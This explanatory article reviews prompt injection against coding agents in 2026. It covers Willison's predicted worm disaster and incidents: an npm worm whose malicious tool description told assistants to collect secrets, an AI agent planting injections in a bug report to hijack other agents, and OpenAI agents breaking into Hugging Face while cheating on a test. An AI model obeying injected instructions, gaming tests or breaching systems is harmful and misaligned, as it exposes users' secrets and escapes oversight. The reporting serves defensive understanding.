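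Some researchers also work across the camps, and still do after seeing several approaches fail at close range. Nicholas Carlini, who helped break 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, contributed to Anthropic's article on auto mode, as did Javier Rando. Sahar Abdelnabi worked on the first demonstrations of indirect injection, then on a detector that uses a model's internal activity and a public contest for attackers. More recently, Abdelnabi has argued that agents may always fall for some injections.

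Positions have moved over the past year or so. Microsoft has gone from research on information-flow control to early products. Anthropic described auto mode cautiously in March 2026 but had made it the default on most plans by August. Willison now credits training with making attacks much harder. He has also become keener on limiting what agents can reach, because he has noticed how good the newest models have become at getting through firewalls when they treat an instruction as legitimate.

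### The disaster Willison predicted

Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, forecast a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within the year. He took the comparison with the space shuttle lost in 1986 from an essay by Rehberger about organisations that grow used to unsafe practices because nothing has gone wrong yet. In the worst case he described, a worm (a self-spreading program) would use prompt injection to infect programmers' computers and then add itself to the software packages they publish. He admitted that he had been making similar predictions every six months and that they kept failing.

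Several events in 2026 came close. One was the February attack on Cline, which began with prompt injection but didn't spread from one computer to another. Machine Herald's *Prompt Injection in AI Issue Triage Bot* (2026), an article on an AI-written news site, reports that an unauthorised version of Cline installed unwanted software for about eight hours and that Cline had roughly 418,000 downloads a month.

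Another attack, which Endor Labs analysed, came closer to Willison's worst case. A worm on npm, the main store of shared JavaScript code, stole passwords and keys and copied itself into other packages. It also connected a malicious tool to any coding assistant it found on the computer. The tool's description contained injected instructions for the assistant to collect more secrets, SC Media reports. Prompt injection helped with the theft, but the worm spread by conventional means. npm has since removed all the known malicious packages.

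Most of the other large incidents did not depend on prompt injection. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes Miasma, a worm from June that hid commands in settings files so that opening a project could run them. Heaton's *The worm you catch by opening a file* (2026) reports that in August the ChainDrop worm infected 444 npm packages with a combined two billion or so downloads a month. It too could start when a programmer opened a project. Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) explains that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they were trying to cheat on a test, and no outsider had planted instructions for them.

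Researchers have kept finding ways to attack agents. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes attacks demonstrated in August on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The flaw in Google's agent received the maximum score on the standard severity scale, and all three companies released fixes. In a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an AI agent hid an injection in a public bug report to hijack other coding agents. The institute knows of no real harm from it.

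As of early December, the disaster Willison predicted doesn't seem to have happened. In August he was still forecasting it and hoping to be wrong by the end of the year. Better models and sandboxes may be part of the reason. But judging by the year's worms, criminals also seem to have had little need for prompt injection, since they could run their code on a programmer's computer without having to fool a model.
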